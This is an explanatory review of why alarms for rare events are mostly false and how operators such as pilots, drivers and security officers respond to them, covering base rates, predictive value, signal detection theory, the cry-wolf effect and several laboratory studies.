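# How operators respond to rare and mostly false alarms

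## Why most alarms are false when real events are rare

An alarm system monitors a process for signs of danger so that a person doesn't have to watch it all the time. Examples include smoke detectors in houses, bedside monitors for patients, and collision warnings in cars. The operator is the person who supervises the system and must decide what to do when it sounds. Most operators are also doing other work, such as a pilot flying the plane, a nurse caring for another patient, or a security officer doing a task unrelated to security.

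An alarm's usefulness depends on whether the operator can believe it. When the dangerous event is rare, most alarms will be false as a matter of arithmetic, even if the detector is very good. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, expected a low share of true alarms even from very sensitive detectors with very strict settings, and noted that operators often respond slowly or not at all as a result. How operators respond to mostly false alarms is a question for experiments. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, trace the study of people and alarms as a joint system to work by Pollack and Madans in 1964 and a detailed analysis by Sorkin and Woods in 1985.

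### Four outcomes and four rates

In any one case the event is either present or absent, and the detector either sounds or stays silent. If it sounds for a real event, that is a hit; if it stays silent, a miss. If it sounds when there is no event, that is a false alarm, and the remaining outcome is a correct silence, which textbooks call a correct rejection. Cazares (2017), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, counts the four for an invented machine that screens air cargo for explosives:

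| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Item contains a threat (100 items) | 90 hits | 10 misses |
| Item contains no threat (10,000 items) | 500 false alarms | 9,500 correct silences |

Each row gives one rate. The hit rate is the share of real events for which the detector sounds, here 90 out of 100. The false alarm rate is the share of event-free cases in which it sounds, here 500 out of 10,000, or 5%. Each column gives another rate. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the probability that an event is present given an alarm. An event was present for 90 of the 590 alarms, so the PPV is about 15%. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the probability that no event is present given silence. No event was present in 9,500 of the 9,510 cases without an alarm, so the NPV is about 99.9%.

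Cazares calls the row figures the developer's view of the machine and the column figures the operator's. In the developer's test, somebody has planted the explosives and knows where they are, and a machine that finds 90% of them while stopping 5% of the harmless items looks respectable. The operator sees only the alarms, and after opening the item finds nothing 85 times in 100. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, assume that with experience operators may form a fairly accurate picture of the two predictive values, but not of the hit rate and false alarm rate behind them.

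### Evidence, sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, the standard account of why detectors make errors, starts from the fact that a detector works from indirect evidence. It measures something, such as the density of particles in the air or the predicted distance between two aircraft, and reduces it to a number that tends to be higher when danger is present. But harmless conditions can also produce high numbers. Cooking, for example, can put more particles into the air than a fire that has just started. A plot of how often each value occurs in quiet periods and during real events therefore shows two overlapping humps. For a value in the overlap, no rule based on that number alone can determine with certainty whether the event is real.

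Sensitivity and threshold then determine the detector's performance. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the humps relative to their width. Better sensors and algorithms move the humps apart, so fewer cases fall in the overlap. The threshold is the value above which the alarm sounds. With a lower threshold, the detector misses fewer events but gives more false alarms, and a higher threshold does the reverse. Changing the threshold doesn't move the humps, so reducing both kinds of error requires higher sensitivity.

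Neither property depends on how common the dangerous event is. The base rate, meaning the share of all monitored cases or periods in which the event is present, is a property of what is being monitored, and it affects how likely an alarm is to be true.

### From the base rate to the predictive value

Write b for the base rate, h for the hit rate and f for the false alarm rate. The share of all periods that contain both an event and an alarm is b × h. The share that are quiet and have an alarm all the same is (1 − b) × f. Every alarm belongs to one group or the other, so the probability that an alarm is true is the first group's share of the total:

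PPV = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

This is Bayes' rule. The same reasoning applied to silences gives

NPV = ((1 − b) × (1 − f)) / ((1 − b) × (1 − f) + b × (1 − h))

Suppose that one period in 10,000 contains a dangerous event, and that the detector catches 99% of events and sounds in 1% of quiet periods. In a million periods there are 100 events, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also sounds in 1% of the 999,900 quiet periods, which adds 9,999 false alarms. The operator therefore hears 10,098 alarms, of which 99, or one in 102, are true. The share of alarms that are true, called the predictive value, is about 1%.

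Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, presents the same figures as a medical puzzle. A test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, one person in 10,000 has the disease, and the result is positive. He asks readers to guess their chance of being ill before he works it out, and admits that the answer surprised him too. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of judging by the test's accuracy and forgetting how rare the condition is.

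Raising the detector's hit rate to 100% would barely help in this example. It would add one true alarm to the 99, but the predictive value would stay at about 1% because the many quiet periods would still produce 9,999 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be true at the original hit rate, there could be only 99 false ones in the 999,900 quiet periods, a false alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000. For nine in ten to be true, the rate would have to fall to about 1 in 91,000. As a rough guide, an alarm is more likely to be true than false only if the detector's false alarm rate is lower than the base rate of the event it is meant to detect.

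The calculation is quicker with odds. In a note on detector likelihoods from MIT CSAIL, a computer science laboratory, the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate measures the detector's reliability, regardless of how often the event happens. Multiplying the odds before the alarm by this ratio gives the odds after it. Here the ratio is 99, so an alarm raises the odds of a real event from 1:9,999 to 1:101.

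Although only about 1% of alarms are true, an alarm raises the probability of danger about a hundredfold. An operator who assumes that every alarm means danger is present will be wrong 101 times in 102, but dismissing alarms as noise discards good evidence. Silence lowers the probability of danger about a hundredfold, since only one of the 989,902 silent periods contains an event.

In a laboratory study, Manzey and colleagues varied the predictive value of a simulated alarm system by changing only how often critical events occurred. As the PPV rose from 0.1 to 0.9 across conditions, the NPV fell from 0.98 to 0.41. An operator therefore learns little from a report that an alarm system is "90% reliable" unless it also describes the setting in which that figure was measured.

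### Collision warnings and intrusion detection

Researchers in two fields reached this result within a few years of each other. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, examined devices meant to warn a driver of an impending crash. They acknowledged that the technology was progressing well, with cheap and reliable radar, low-noise sensors, and accurate algorithms for particular kinds of crash such as rear-end collisions, and that some systems combined high detection rates with low false alarm rates. Even with such systems, they argued, the probability of a collision given a warning could be quite low, because a driver is hardly ever about to crash. Experience with other technologies had already shown that people dislike false warnings.

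In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that the false alarm rate, rather than the ability to recognise an attack, limits what an intrusion detector can do. The example in this paper and its longer 2000 version is a small site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. Its computers write about a million audit records (logged entries of user or program actions) a day. One or two real intrusions occur daily, and each leaves traces in about ten records. With two intrusions a day, 20 of the million records are evidence of attack, a base rate of 1 in 50,000.

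Axelsson then calculates that if a detector had a perfect hit rate and a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of its alarms would be true. If it caught a more realistic 70% of intrusions, 58% would still be true, which again shows how little the hit rate matters. But at a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the site's one security officer would receive 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones. About 2% of alarms would be true, and Axelsson thinks nobody would then care when the alarm went off. The NPV stays close to 1 in all these cases.

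Axelsson compared this requirement with the published tests of real detectors he could find. The detectors that flag unusual behaviour had false alarm rates at least ten times too high, and some systems' rates were up to a thousand times too high, so perhaps one alarm in ten, or one in a thousand, would be true. The best detectors that look for known attack patterns came close to the requirement. He was wary of that result because the main evaluation used simulated network traffic, and he suspected that the harmless traffic in the test was too similar to the harmless traffic used for training.

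The argument is weakest in its inputs. Axelsson acknowledged that he guessed the number of intrusions, and he had no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate. He assumed a limit of about 50% false alarms, and took research on process plants such as power stations and paper mills to suggest that most operators would have stopped trusting the device by that point. The conclusion still holds if the guesses are far off. With ten times as many intrusions, a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would still leave more than four in five alarms false. He also expected the problem to get worse over time, because faster computers write more records while the number of intrusions need not grow as quickly. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a survey by Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), treats his constraint as one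 that still applies, and cites a large site where about 1 in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a real attack.

### What moving the threshold buys and costs

If false alarms are the trouble, the obvious cure is a higher threshold. The worked example shows the price. Assume that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, placed so that the original threshold gives the 99% hit rate and the 1% false alarm rate. Sensitivity is then fixed (d′ is about 4.7, a very good detector), and only the threshold moves. For a million periods containing 100 events, the results are:

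| Threshold | Hit rate | False alarm rate | False alarms | Events missed | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 99.9% | 5.9% | about 59,000 | 0.1 | 0.17% |
| Original | 99% | 1% | 9,999 | 1 | 1% |
| Higher | 81% | 0.008% | 81 | 19 | 50% |

For half of the alarms to be real, the threshold has to be so high that the detector misses nearly one event in five. As the threshold is lowered, each additional event caught brings more false alarms than the last. Lowering it from the higher setting to the original one catches 18 more events and adds about 550 false alarms for each. Lowering it again, from the original setting to the lower one, adds about 54,000 false alarms for each additional event caught.

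Whether the extra false alarms are worth accepting depends on how much harm a missed event does. If one miss does as much harm as 10,000 false alarms, lowering the threshold from the higher setting to the original is well worth it, but lowering it again is not. Designers of safety equipment mostly think this way, though seldom with explicit numbers. They reason that a false alarm takes a minute of someone's time, while a miss may destroy an aircraft. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, describe this as the fail-safe approach, in which designers try to minimize misses and most alarm systems are therefore prone to false alarms.

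The comparison above is incomplete in two ways. First, false alarms can do serious harm. A teaching page from Hanover College explains the four outcomes with the case of a US Navy crew who mistook a civilian airliner for a military jet, which in the theory's terms was a false alarm, and one that endangered the civilians aboard. Second, the comparison treats every hit by the detector as an event averted, but a hit is only a sound or a light until a person acts on it. Wickens and Colcombe point out that designers do not always realise that if a flood of false alarms leads the operator to ignore the device, the detector and the operator together may do worse than the detector's own hit rate would suggest. The size of that loss has to be measured by studying people.

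Wickens and Colcombe's experiments show the trade-off between misses and false alerts. Student pilots kept a cursor on target with a joystick, as a stand-in for flying, while a display in the corner of the screen showed other aircraft. An imperfect detector warned of aircraft that would pass too close. In each block of about 14 minutes, 80 aircraft went by, and with the simple two-state alert 46 of them were real conflicts. With a neutral threshold, the detector missed 10 conflicts and gave 10 false alerts. With a lower threshold, it missed 4 and gave 16. The predictive value fell only from 78% to 72%, because more than half the aircraft were on a conflicting course. If one aircraft in a thousand had been a threat, about one alert in 380 would have been true at the neutral threshold and one in 520 at the lower one.

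Warning earlier has much the same effect as lowering the alarm threshold. It gives a person longer to act but requires predicting further ahead. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, describes this as the fundamental trade-off in collision warnings for cars. Earlier alerts make the driver more likely to avoid the hazard, but they are also more likely to be unnecessary. Wickens and Colcombe note the same difficulty for cockpit traffic displays, which predict traffic further ahead than the emergency collision-avoidance system that airliners carry. The paths of distant aircraft are harder to predict, so looking further ahead lowers sensitivity as well as leading to earlier alarms.

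### Raising the base rate with a second detector

The predictive value depends on the base rate as well as the detector's performance, and people can change the base rate by choosing what the detector examines. Cazares does this by sending only the 590 items that set off the cargo screener to a second, more expensive machine. Of these items, 90 are threats and 500 are harmless. The second machine catches 88 of the threats and gives 20 false alarms, so 81% of its 108 alarms are true.

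The second machine has a false alarm rate of 4%, only slightly lower than the first one's 5%. If it screened all 10,100 items by itself, it would give about 98 true alarms and 400 false ones, a predictive value of about 20%. Most of the gain from using both machines comes from the items the first one removes, which raises the share of threats from 1% of the original stream to 15% of the items that reach the second. However, the overall hit rate drops to 88%, because threats that the first machine misses never reach the second.

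Cazares's figures are invented for illustration and rest on the generous assumption that harmless items that set off the first machine are no more likely than others to set off the second. If the same dense block of cheese sets off both machines, the second adds much less. The second stage can also be a person who checks, or a program that sorts alarms before a person sees them. In each case, the gain depends on whether the second stage uses evidence that the first did not.

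### Two meanings of "false alarm rate"

Writers in this field use "false alarm rate" in two senses. In the strict sense, it is the share of event-free cases in which the alarm sounds. Many authors also use it for the share of alarms that are false, which is one minus the PPV. For the detector in the worked example, the first quantity is 1% and the second is 99%. Axelsson uses both senses in the same paper. He demands a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, using the first sense, and elsewhere calls a 50% false alarm rate intolerable, using the second.

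Cazares finds defence and homeland security documents that use the terms interchangeably, and adds a further usage, the number of false alarms per hour or per kilometre. This measure is useful when a detector does not examine separate items. With a cargo screener, one can count the harmless items that raised no alarm. But when a vehicle searches a road for buried bombs, the number of bomb-free places it correctly ignored depends on whether one divides the road into stretches of ten metres or one centimetre, and the strict false alarm rate changes with that choice. A detector that runs continuously raises the same problem, and a rate "per period" is meaningless unless the length of the period is specified.

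Unlike the false alarm rate, the predictive value does not depend on how one divides the day, because it needs only a count of true and false alarms. Axelsson's site, with 100 false alarms and two true ones a day, has a predictive value of 2% whether one divides the day into records, minutes or hours. To interpret a false alarm rate, a reader needs to know what the author divided by.

### Alarms that are correct and still useless

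A nuisance alarm correctly signals the condition it was designed to detect, but no action is needed. For example, when burnt toast sets off a smoke detector, the smoke is real, but nobody needs to leave the house.

Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, distinguish false alarms from unnecessary ones in car collision warnings. A false alarm is a random activation that corresponds to no threat and that the driver cannot make sense of. An unnecessary alarm occurs when a situation meets the algorithm's criteria for a hazard but the driver does not consider it hazardous, for example because the driver may have seen the braking car ahead some time ago. The American rule for airliner cockpits also separates the two. FAA (2022) requires manufacturers to prevent alerts that are "inappropriate or unnecessary", and separately requires a way for the crew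 to suppress the attention-getting part of an alert caused by a failure of the alerting function itself.

Better sensors reduce false alarms in the narrow sense, but they don't prevent alarms set off by smoke from toast, because a more accurate sensor would still detect that smoke. Changing the rule that triggers the alarm helps with these. For example, a kitchen detector could respond to heat instead, or a detector could take account of what the operator already knows.

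Nuisance alarms also make the counts in the four-outcome table less certain, because the counts depend on how the event is defined. The toast alarm was a hit if the event is "smoke", but a false alarm if the event is "a fire that somebody must deal with", and under the second definition the same detector has a lower predictive value. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory*, object that the standard theory assumes every case is cleanly an event or a non-event. They propose combining it with fuzzy logic, which allows a case to be an event to some degree. This could help in cases like the cockpit experiment, where Wickens and Colcombe counted an aircraft that would pass at three miles as a conflict but not one that would pass at four, though a pilot might reasonably want to hear about both. Most published predictive values depend on a sharp cutoff like this,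 so two studies with different cutoffs can report very different shares of false alarms from detectors that behave alike.

### Seldom heard and seldom true

"Rare alarm" can mean an alarm that seldom sounds or one that is seldom true. Suppose a home smoke detector goes off twice a year, a control-room alarm sounds every hour, and each is true one time in twenty. Their predictive values are identical, so by Bayes' rule a person should consider a real event equally likely when either one sounds.

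The console operator and the householder experience these alarms differently. The operator hears 40 alarms in a working week and can expect two of them to be real. After a month or so, the operator has a fair idea of how often the alarm is right, has dealt with several real events, and has lost a good deal of time to false alarms. The householder can expect one real fire in ten years. After five years and ten alarms, there is a 60% chance that all ten were false, in which case the householder can't tell from experience whether the detector is right one time in twenty or never, and has had no practice responding to a fire.

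Experiments mostly resemble the console, with frequent alarms, because a researcher who has a volunteer for an afternoon needs many alarms to measure anything. In the first of Wickens and Colcombe's experiments, the two-state alert sounded about once every 18 seconds, and nearly four alerts in five were correct. The smoke detector sounds twice a year and is almost always wrong. Researchers have to account for both differences before applying a laboratory result to an alarm of that kind. The difference in frequency is harder to address because no volunteer will spend ten years in an experiment waiting for rare alarms.

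## Response time to doubtful alarms in tracking tasks

Most operators have other work to do, so an experiment on response time needs a task to stand in for that work. A common choice is a tracking task, in which the participant uses a joystick to hold a cursor on a target while a computer keeps pushing it off. The computer records how far the cursor strays, and the average distance is the tracking error.

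Steering a car and flying a plane by hand both require the eyes and a hand almost constantly, and performance suffers when the person looks away. Researchers can therefore use tracking error to measure how much an interruption harms performance. Without a competing task, participants would have no reason not to answer every alarm immediately, and false alarms would disrupt very little.

Researchers can also adjust how much neglect affects tracking performance. Colcombe (2006), in *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations*, used two versions of the task with student pilots. In the stable version, a neglected cursor drifted away but eventually returned to the centre by itself. In the unstable version, it kept moving away until the pilot corrected it. The average error was nearly twice as large in the unstable version.

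### Short and long response times

Getty and colleagues had participants perform a tracking task while an automated detector warned them of danger. Bonuses and penalties depended on both tracking accuracy and the speed of response to warnings, so time spent on one task left less for the other. The researchers varied the share of warnings that were true, known as their predictive value, and measured how long participants took to respond.

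Response times were short when the predictive value was high and mostly long when it was low. At middle-to-low values they were bimodal, with many quick responses, many slow ones and few in between. Manzey and colleagues, reviewing the experiment two decades later, reported that immediate responses predominated when at least 39% of the warnings were true, and slow ones when only 25% were, the lowest level tested.

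The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond more slowly or less often to alarms after experiencing false ones. Getty and colleagues concluded that their participants' strategies were essentially optimal for the experiment's costs and benefits, so participants who delayed at low predictive values were doing roughly what the payoffs rewarded. The effect is therefore not necessarily a mistake, although its name comes from a fable in which villagers wrongly ignore the boy when the wolf is real.

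### When it pays to wait

A small calculation shows how waiting can be the better choice. Suppose that turning to an alarm at once costs C points in lost tracking, whether the alarm is true or false. If the alarm is true, the quick response earns G points more than a later one would. If it is false, speed earns nothing. The alternative is to carry on tracking and deal with the alarm at a convenient moment, which costs nothing and earns no bonus for speed. On average, then, turning at once gains PPV × G and loses C, so it pays when

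PPV × G > C

The values G = 10 and C = 3 are invented, chosen to put the break-even point, C/G, at a predictive value of 30%. When 25% of alarms are true, an immediate response gains 2.5 points on average and loses 3, for a net loss of 0.5 points per alarm. When 39% are true, it gains 3.9 points and loses 3, for a net gain of 0.9.

A compromise, such as waiting for half the usual delay, doesn't help. If the bonus and the tracking cost both shrink steadily as the person waits, half the delay brings half of each:

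| Share of alarms that are true | Respond at once | Wait half the delay | Wait for a convenient moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 39% | +0.9 | +0.45 | 0 |

The best choice in each row is at one end, so a person following this rule will respond either immediately or late, which explains the gap between the quick and slow responses.

Participants who follow the rule above can still differ in whether they respond at once or wait at the same predictive value, because they have to learn that value from the alarms they hear. A person who knew it exactly would switch completely from waiting to responding at once at 30%. Suppose instead that everyone has heard 20 alarms and judges the predictive value from those. If the true value is 25%, about one person in five will by chance have heard a run in which more than 30% of the alarms were true, and will respond at once. If the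 true value is 39%, about one in seven will have heard a run in which fewer than 30% were true, and will wait.

One person can also respond differently from one alarm to the next, because C changes from moment to moment. Turning away does little harm to tracking when the cursor is steady on the target and much more when it is sliding off. Colcombe found a similar pattern when she replaced tracking with mental arithmetic. Pilots looked at three pairs of numbers, such as a current and a desired heading, for ten seconds, and then had ten seconds to say the differences aloud. They took an average of 4.9 seconds to respond to a traffic conflict when the alert came early in the problem, 6.4 seconds when it came in the middle and 11.2 seconds when it came late. She interprets the increase as a strategic delay by pilots who wanted to finish the calculation first. The late interruptions did not make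 their arithmetic worse.

Wrong choices near the break-even point also have little effect on the score. At a predictive value of 31%, a person who waits when they should have responded loses a tenth of a point per alarm, which is far too little to notice amid the score's ordinary variation. So a group can be sharply divided and still have an "essentially optimal" strategy, because neither half loses many points.

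This result is more useful to a designer than the finding that false alarms slow people down. With the invented values, urging participants to respond faster to alarms that are true 25% of the time would lower their scores. Making the main task easier to leave would work better. If C fell from 3 to 2, perhaps because the cursor held still on its own for a few seconds, the break-even point would drop to 20%, and responding immediately to these alarms would raise scores.

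But "optimal" here means optimal for the payoffs the experimenters chose. The experiment is evidence that people can adjust to a set of bonuses and penalties, not that an employer has set the real ones correctly or that the 25% to 39% range applies elsewhere. If the benefit of responding quickly to a true alarm were 1,000 times the harm of an interruption, responding at once would be worthwhile even if only one alarm in 500 were true.

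### What an average response time leaves out

Most experiments on alarms report an average response time for each condition. When responses fall into a quick group and a slow group, the average may not be close to any actual response time. For example, if half of the responses took 1 second and the other half took 9, the average would be 5 seconds.

Changes in the average are just as easy to misread. If the share of quick responses falls from 80% to 60%, the average rises from 2.6 seconds to 4.2, even though the quick responses are as quick as before. Someone who sees only the average could conclude that everyone had become 1.6 seconds slower. If the danger leaves 4 seconds to act, 60% of the responses are still in time, whereas none would be if everyone took 4.2 seconds.

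To find out whether an alarm still works, researchers therefore have to report the whole distribution of response times, or at least the share of responses made before a deadline. Training might also need to differ between operators who have all become a little slower and operators who put off two alarms in five. The first group may need a clearer display, while the second has decided which task comes first.

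### Student pilots and traffic alerts

Wickens and Colcombe's two cockpit experiments had more mixed results. In each, twelve pilots clicked on any aircraft they judged to be a conflict and chose which way to send it. The experimenters told them to put slightly more emphasis on tracking, because flying the aircraft has priority over navigating, and warned them that the alerts would sometimes be wrong. The detector had the neutral threshold for the first group and the lower one for the second, which led to more false alerts and fewer misses.

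The two groups' average response times, 8.9 and 9.5 seconds, were not reliably different overall, although the researchers had expected the second group to respond more slowly. Responses were slower with more false alerts only when the tracking was stable and, less certainly, when the alerts had an extra intermediate level. Colcombe's dissertation, which includes these two experiments and two others, reports a delay of about a second.

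With the simple two-state alert, one comparison went against the cry-wolf effect. Pilots in the first group responded more slowly to conflicts that had set off an alert than to conflicts the detector had missed. Pilots in the second group, which had more false alerts, responded faster to the conflicts that had set off an alert. Wickens and Colcombe take this to mean that the second group depended more on the alert, both when it sounded and when it was silent.

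One likely reason these results differ from those of Getty and colleagues is that the predictive value fell only from 78% to 72%, staying well above the range in which Getty's participants began to delay. Under the payoff rule, a fall of that size changes the best response only if the break-even point lies between the two values. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their results to systems with predictive values well below 50%, where they think the minor delays they saw could grow.

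The way the researchers measured response time may also have hidden some of the effect. According to the dissertation, they measured from when an aircraft appeared on the screen to when the pilot clicked on it. That interval includes time before the alert, when the pilot could spot the conflict unaided, so any delay in responding to the alert is only part of the measured time.

A one-second rise in the average response time could mean that every response came a second later, or that one in five came five seconds later. The alert sounded five seconds before the other aircraft's closest approach, so in the second case a fifth of the responses would have been delayed by the full warning time.

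The group with more false alerts tracked better, even though it was interrupted more often. Its average tracking error was 245, against 274 for the group with fewer, or about 11% less. Wickens and Colcombe attribute this to its detector also missing fewer conflicts, so pilots had less need to check the traffic display when the detector was silent and had more attention left for the cursor.

There are two reasons to be careful with this finding. First, the difference is statistically weak. With two groups of twelve, the reported test value means that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 9% of the time, not 5% as the paper states. Second, Colcombe's eye-movement recordings don't support the simplest form of the explanation. Pilots looked at the tracking task 53% of the time and at the traffic display 28% of the time, with no difference between the experiments. She suggests that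 fewer misses freed attention more generally, without changing where pilots looked, which is possible but harder to test. The dissertation's abstract describes worse tracking with more false alarms, but its results and discussion report better tracking, as the published paper does.

Pilots in the second group were also much better at telling conflicts from harmless aircraft. Their sensitivity (d′) was 3.38, compared with 1.89 in the first group, although the two detectors were nearly equal. Colcombe suspects that the pilots traded speed for accuracy, because a pilot who responds later sees more of the other aircraft's path and can judge it more easily. But the delay was small and appeared only in some conditions, and according to the published paper, the size of the improvement remains somewhat unexplained. If Colcombe is right, some slowness after false alarms is useful checking, though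 it is still dangerous when an event leaves no time for it.

An earlier experiment found the opposite of the cry-wolf effect under heavy load. Colcombe describes work by Bustamante, Anderson and Bliss (2004), in which participants tracked a target and managed resources while monitoring a system that had an alarm. When tracking was hard, the alarm sped up their monitoring responses if its threshold was low or medium, but not if it was high, even though the low threshold gave the most false alarms. Busy people may have gained more from an alarm that seldom missed anything than they lost from its errors. The researchers reported only the monitoring times, so any harm to the tracking is unknown.

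The pilot experiments and this one suggest that a moderate number of extra false alarms need not slow people much if misses also become rarer. They provide little evidence about alarms that are false nine times in ten.

### Warning drivers of hazards

Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, ran two experiments that used short dashcam clips of real traffic instead of a tracking task. They measured how fast young licensed drivers spotted hazards that needed an immediate response. The warning was three beeps.

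In the first experiment every clip contained a hazard, and the driver pressed a key to report whether it was on the left or the right. The beeps started half a second or a quarter of a second before the hazard began to develop, at the same moment, or a tenth of a second after. In the block with warnings, one clip in five had no beeps. With the earliest warning, drivers responded about 400 milliseconds faster than with none, but made about 3% more errors about the side. Even beeps that came slightly late sped up responses somewhat.

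Responding 400 milliseconds sooner could matter on the road, because a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 11 metres in that time. But the warnings that produced this improvement were never false. Song and Wolfe describe them as 80% reliable because they accompanied 80% of the hazards, which is their hit rate. Their predictive value was 100%.

The second experiment added false warnings and clips without a hazard. Forty-eight new drivers had to decide whether there was a hazard before reporting which side it was on. For one group 80% of the warnings were true, and for the other 50%. Neither group spotted hazards faster or more accurately with the warnings than without them. In a Bayesian analysis, the response times were about 12 times as likely if the warnings made no difference as if they did.

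An ideal observer in the 50% group would do the same. Half of all the clips contained a hazard, so a warning that was true half the time gave no information, and participants lost nothing by ignoring it. The 80% group is more interesting because a warning raised the odds of a hazard from even to four to one, and participants in Getty's experiment responded quickly to warnings that were true far less often.

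The results may differ because Getty's participants had a second task and Song and Wolfe's did not. Getty's participants were tracking a cursor and used the warning to decide when to leave it. Song and Wolfe's were already watching the road for hazards, so the beeps added little to what they could see, and G in the payoff calculation was small. Song and Wolfe also point out that the drivers were right 93% of the time on average, which left little room for improvement, and that warnings might help more if the driver were distracted. A driving study by Lee, McGhee, Brown and Reyes (2002) gives some support for that. According to Colcombe, drivers in that study who were occupied with a second task had 80% fewer collisions with an early warning than with none.

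Besides the false warnings, three other things changed between the two experiments. The share of clips with a hazard fell from 100% to 50%. True warnings in the second experiment came only at the hazard's onset, so it lacked the earlier warnings that had helped most. Drivers also had a harder question to answer. Response times in comparable conditions rose from about 0.3 seconds to 1.7, an increase far larger than any time the warnings had saved. This is consistent with false alarms making drivers stop using the beeps, but that effect can't be separated from the effects of the other changes.

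Song and Wolfe also raise the possibility that people react more to the number of false alarms than to the proportion of alarms that are false. Their participants encountered at least 20 false alarms in a session, while several simulator studies in which drivers tolerated false alarms had eight or fewer. Nobody has established a limit on how many false alarms people will tolerate, and the payoff rule does not include one, since it depends only on the chance that the current alarm is true. If there is a limit, the proportion of false alarms in a brief experiment is a poor guide to how people will respond over years of use.

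### From an afternoon to one alarm a month

Each pilot in Wickens and Colcombe's second experiment received 232 two-state alerts in one session of four blocks. An operator whose alarm sounds once a month would take about 19 years to hear that many, so it is unclear how much we can learn about that operator from such sessions.

They support the general logic fairly well. People take into account that responding interrupts their other work, and they delay longer when the alarm is less likely to be true and their current work is harder to leave. None of this requires frequent alarms, and the payoff rule has no term for frequency.

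But the rule depends on what the operator believes the alarm's predictive value to be, and someone who hears one alarm a month, like the householder with the smoke detector, learns the actual value slowly. Such an operator may rely more on what colleagues say or on one memorable failure than on a count of true and false alarms. Two people using the same equipment could easily hold very different beliefs, so the split between immediate and late responses should be more pronounced when alarms are rare.

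The predictive values also differ. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) report that aviation officials had asked whether one true alarm in 20 was enough to keep pilots responding rapidly to cockpit warnings. That is a fifth of the lowest level in the experiment by Getty and colleagues. Under the payoff rule, that rate is enough only if a quick response to a true alarm is worth more than 20 times what the pilot loses by turning to an alarm. It clearly is when an aircraft is about to hit the ground. But a pilot who has never had a true warning has experienced only the loss.

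In the laboratory, the same person receives the bonus and pays the penalty within the hour. At work, the consequences can fall on others. Swets and colleagues give the example of a pilot who responds to a wind-shear warning, which signals a sudden change of wind near the runway, by circling the field before landing. This can put extra strain on air traffic control at a busy airport for several hours. Neither the pilot nor the designer of the warning has to deal with that strain, and an experiment that pays individuals for their own scores leaves it out.

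Readiness may be the largest difference between the experiments and real operations. The student pilots practised each task before the experiment, knew that a conflict could come at any moment, and had a hand free for the mouse. Wickens and Colcombe acknowledge that conflicts were more frequent in their experiment than in any typical airspace. Song and Wolfe likewise regard the response times they measured as optimistic, because drivers don't meet 100 near-collisions in an hour. An operator who last heard an alarm a month ago may have to recognise the sound, remember what it refers to and find the right display before deciding whether to act or wait. The laboratory times don't include these steps, and operators need practice with the alarm to complete them faster, whatever the alarm's predictive value.

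## Ignoring, obeying or checking an alarm

People in the tracking experiments mostly chose when to respond to an alarm. Operators can also ignore an alarm or, if the equipment allows it, look at other evidence before deciding whether to obey it, which researchers call cross-checking. Their choice depends on how often the alarm has been right, how much effort checking takes, how much other work they have and how serious they think a mistake would be.

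### Breznitz's experiments with warnings

Researchers commonly cite the psychologist Breznitz (1984) for the idea of the cry-wolf effect. In *Cry Wolf*, he called it the false alarm effect and studied it in people who expected an electric shock. Three warnings, A, B and C, preceded the shock. Participants had three full minutes to take protective action, from the start of A until well into C, but most of those who acted did so as soon as A began. In a later experiment, Breznitz changed how long people had to decide, to try to separate the effect of false alarms on fear from their effect on protective action.

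Residents of the American town of Carnation responded differently to a siren that had sounded falsely many times. One resident, Becker, told the magazine Nautilus that another siren would probably bring a rush of panic, but that she would then wait to find out whether it was real. She thought waiting was probably the wrong decision. Another resident, Ribail, obeyed the siren, driving to an evacuation site each time it sounded.

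Breznitz also tried to restore people's belief in warnings by explaining what had caused the false ones. Mackie (2023) recommends such explanations in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing note for agencies that warn the public. If people understand why a false alarm happened, she writes, their response to the next warning usually doesn't fall. But warnings have become less effective over time for hazards with a high share of false alarms. Predictive value can explain the difference. If an agency explains that a faulty sensor set off the siren and that it has replaced the sensor, the false alarm is poor evidence about the next one. The agency can't offer such an explanation when alarms are false because the event is rare, since the next alarm will probably be false for the same reason.

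### Responding to a share of the alarms

Operators hear many alarms while doing other work. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task that needed both thought and hand control, and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Each alarm combined a green, yellow or red light with a cockpit sound of low, medium or high urgency.

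About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true, which is called probability matching. When 25% of alarms are true, a person who matches responds to about one in four. The other 10% or so responded to nearly every alarm or to nearly none. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), the dissertation on the same research, gives the same figures and also reports that the alarm's urgency and the difficulty of the main task had modest effects on how often, how fast and how accurately people responded.

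A person who matches responds to one alarm in four when one in four is true. Without other evidence, the alarms they respond to are no more likely to be true than the ones they ignore.

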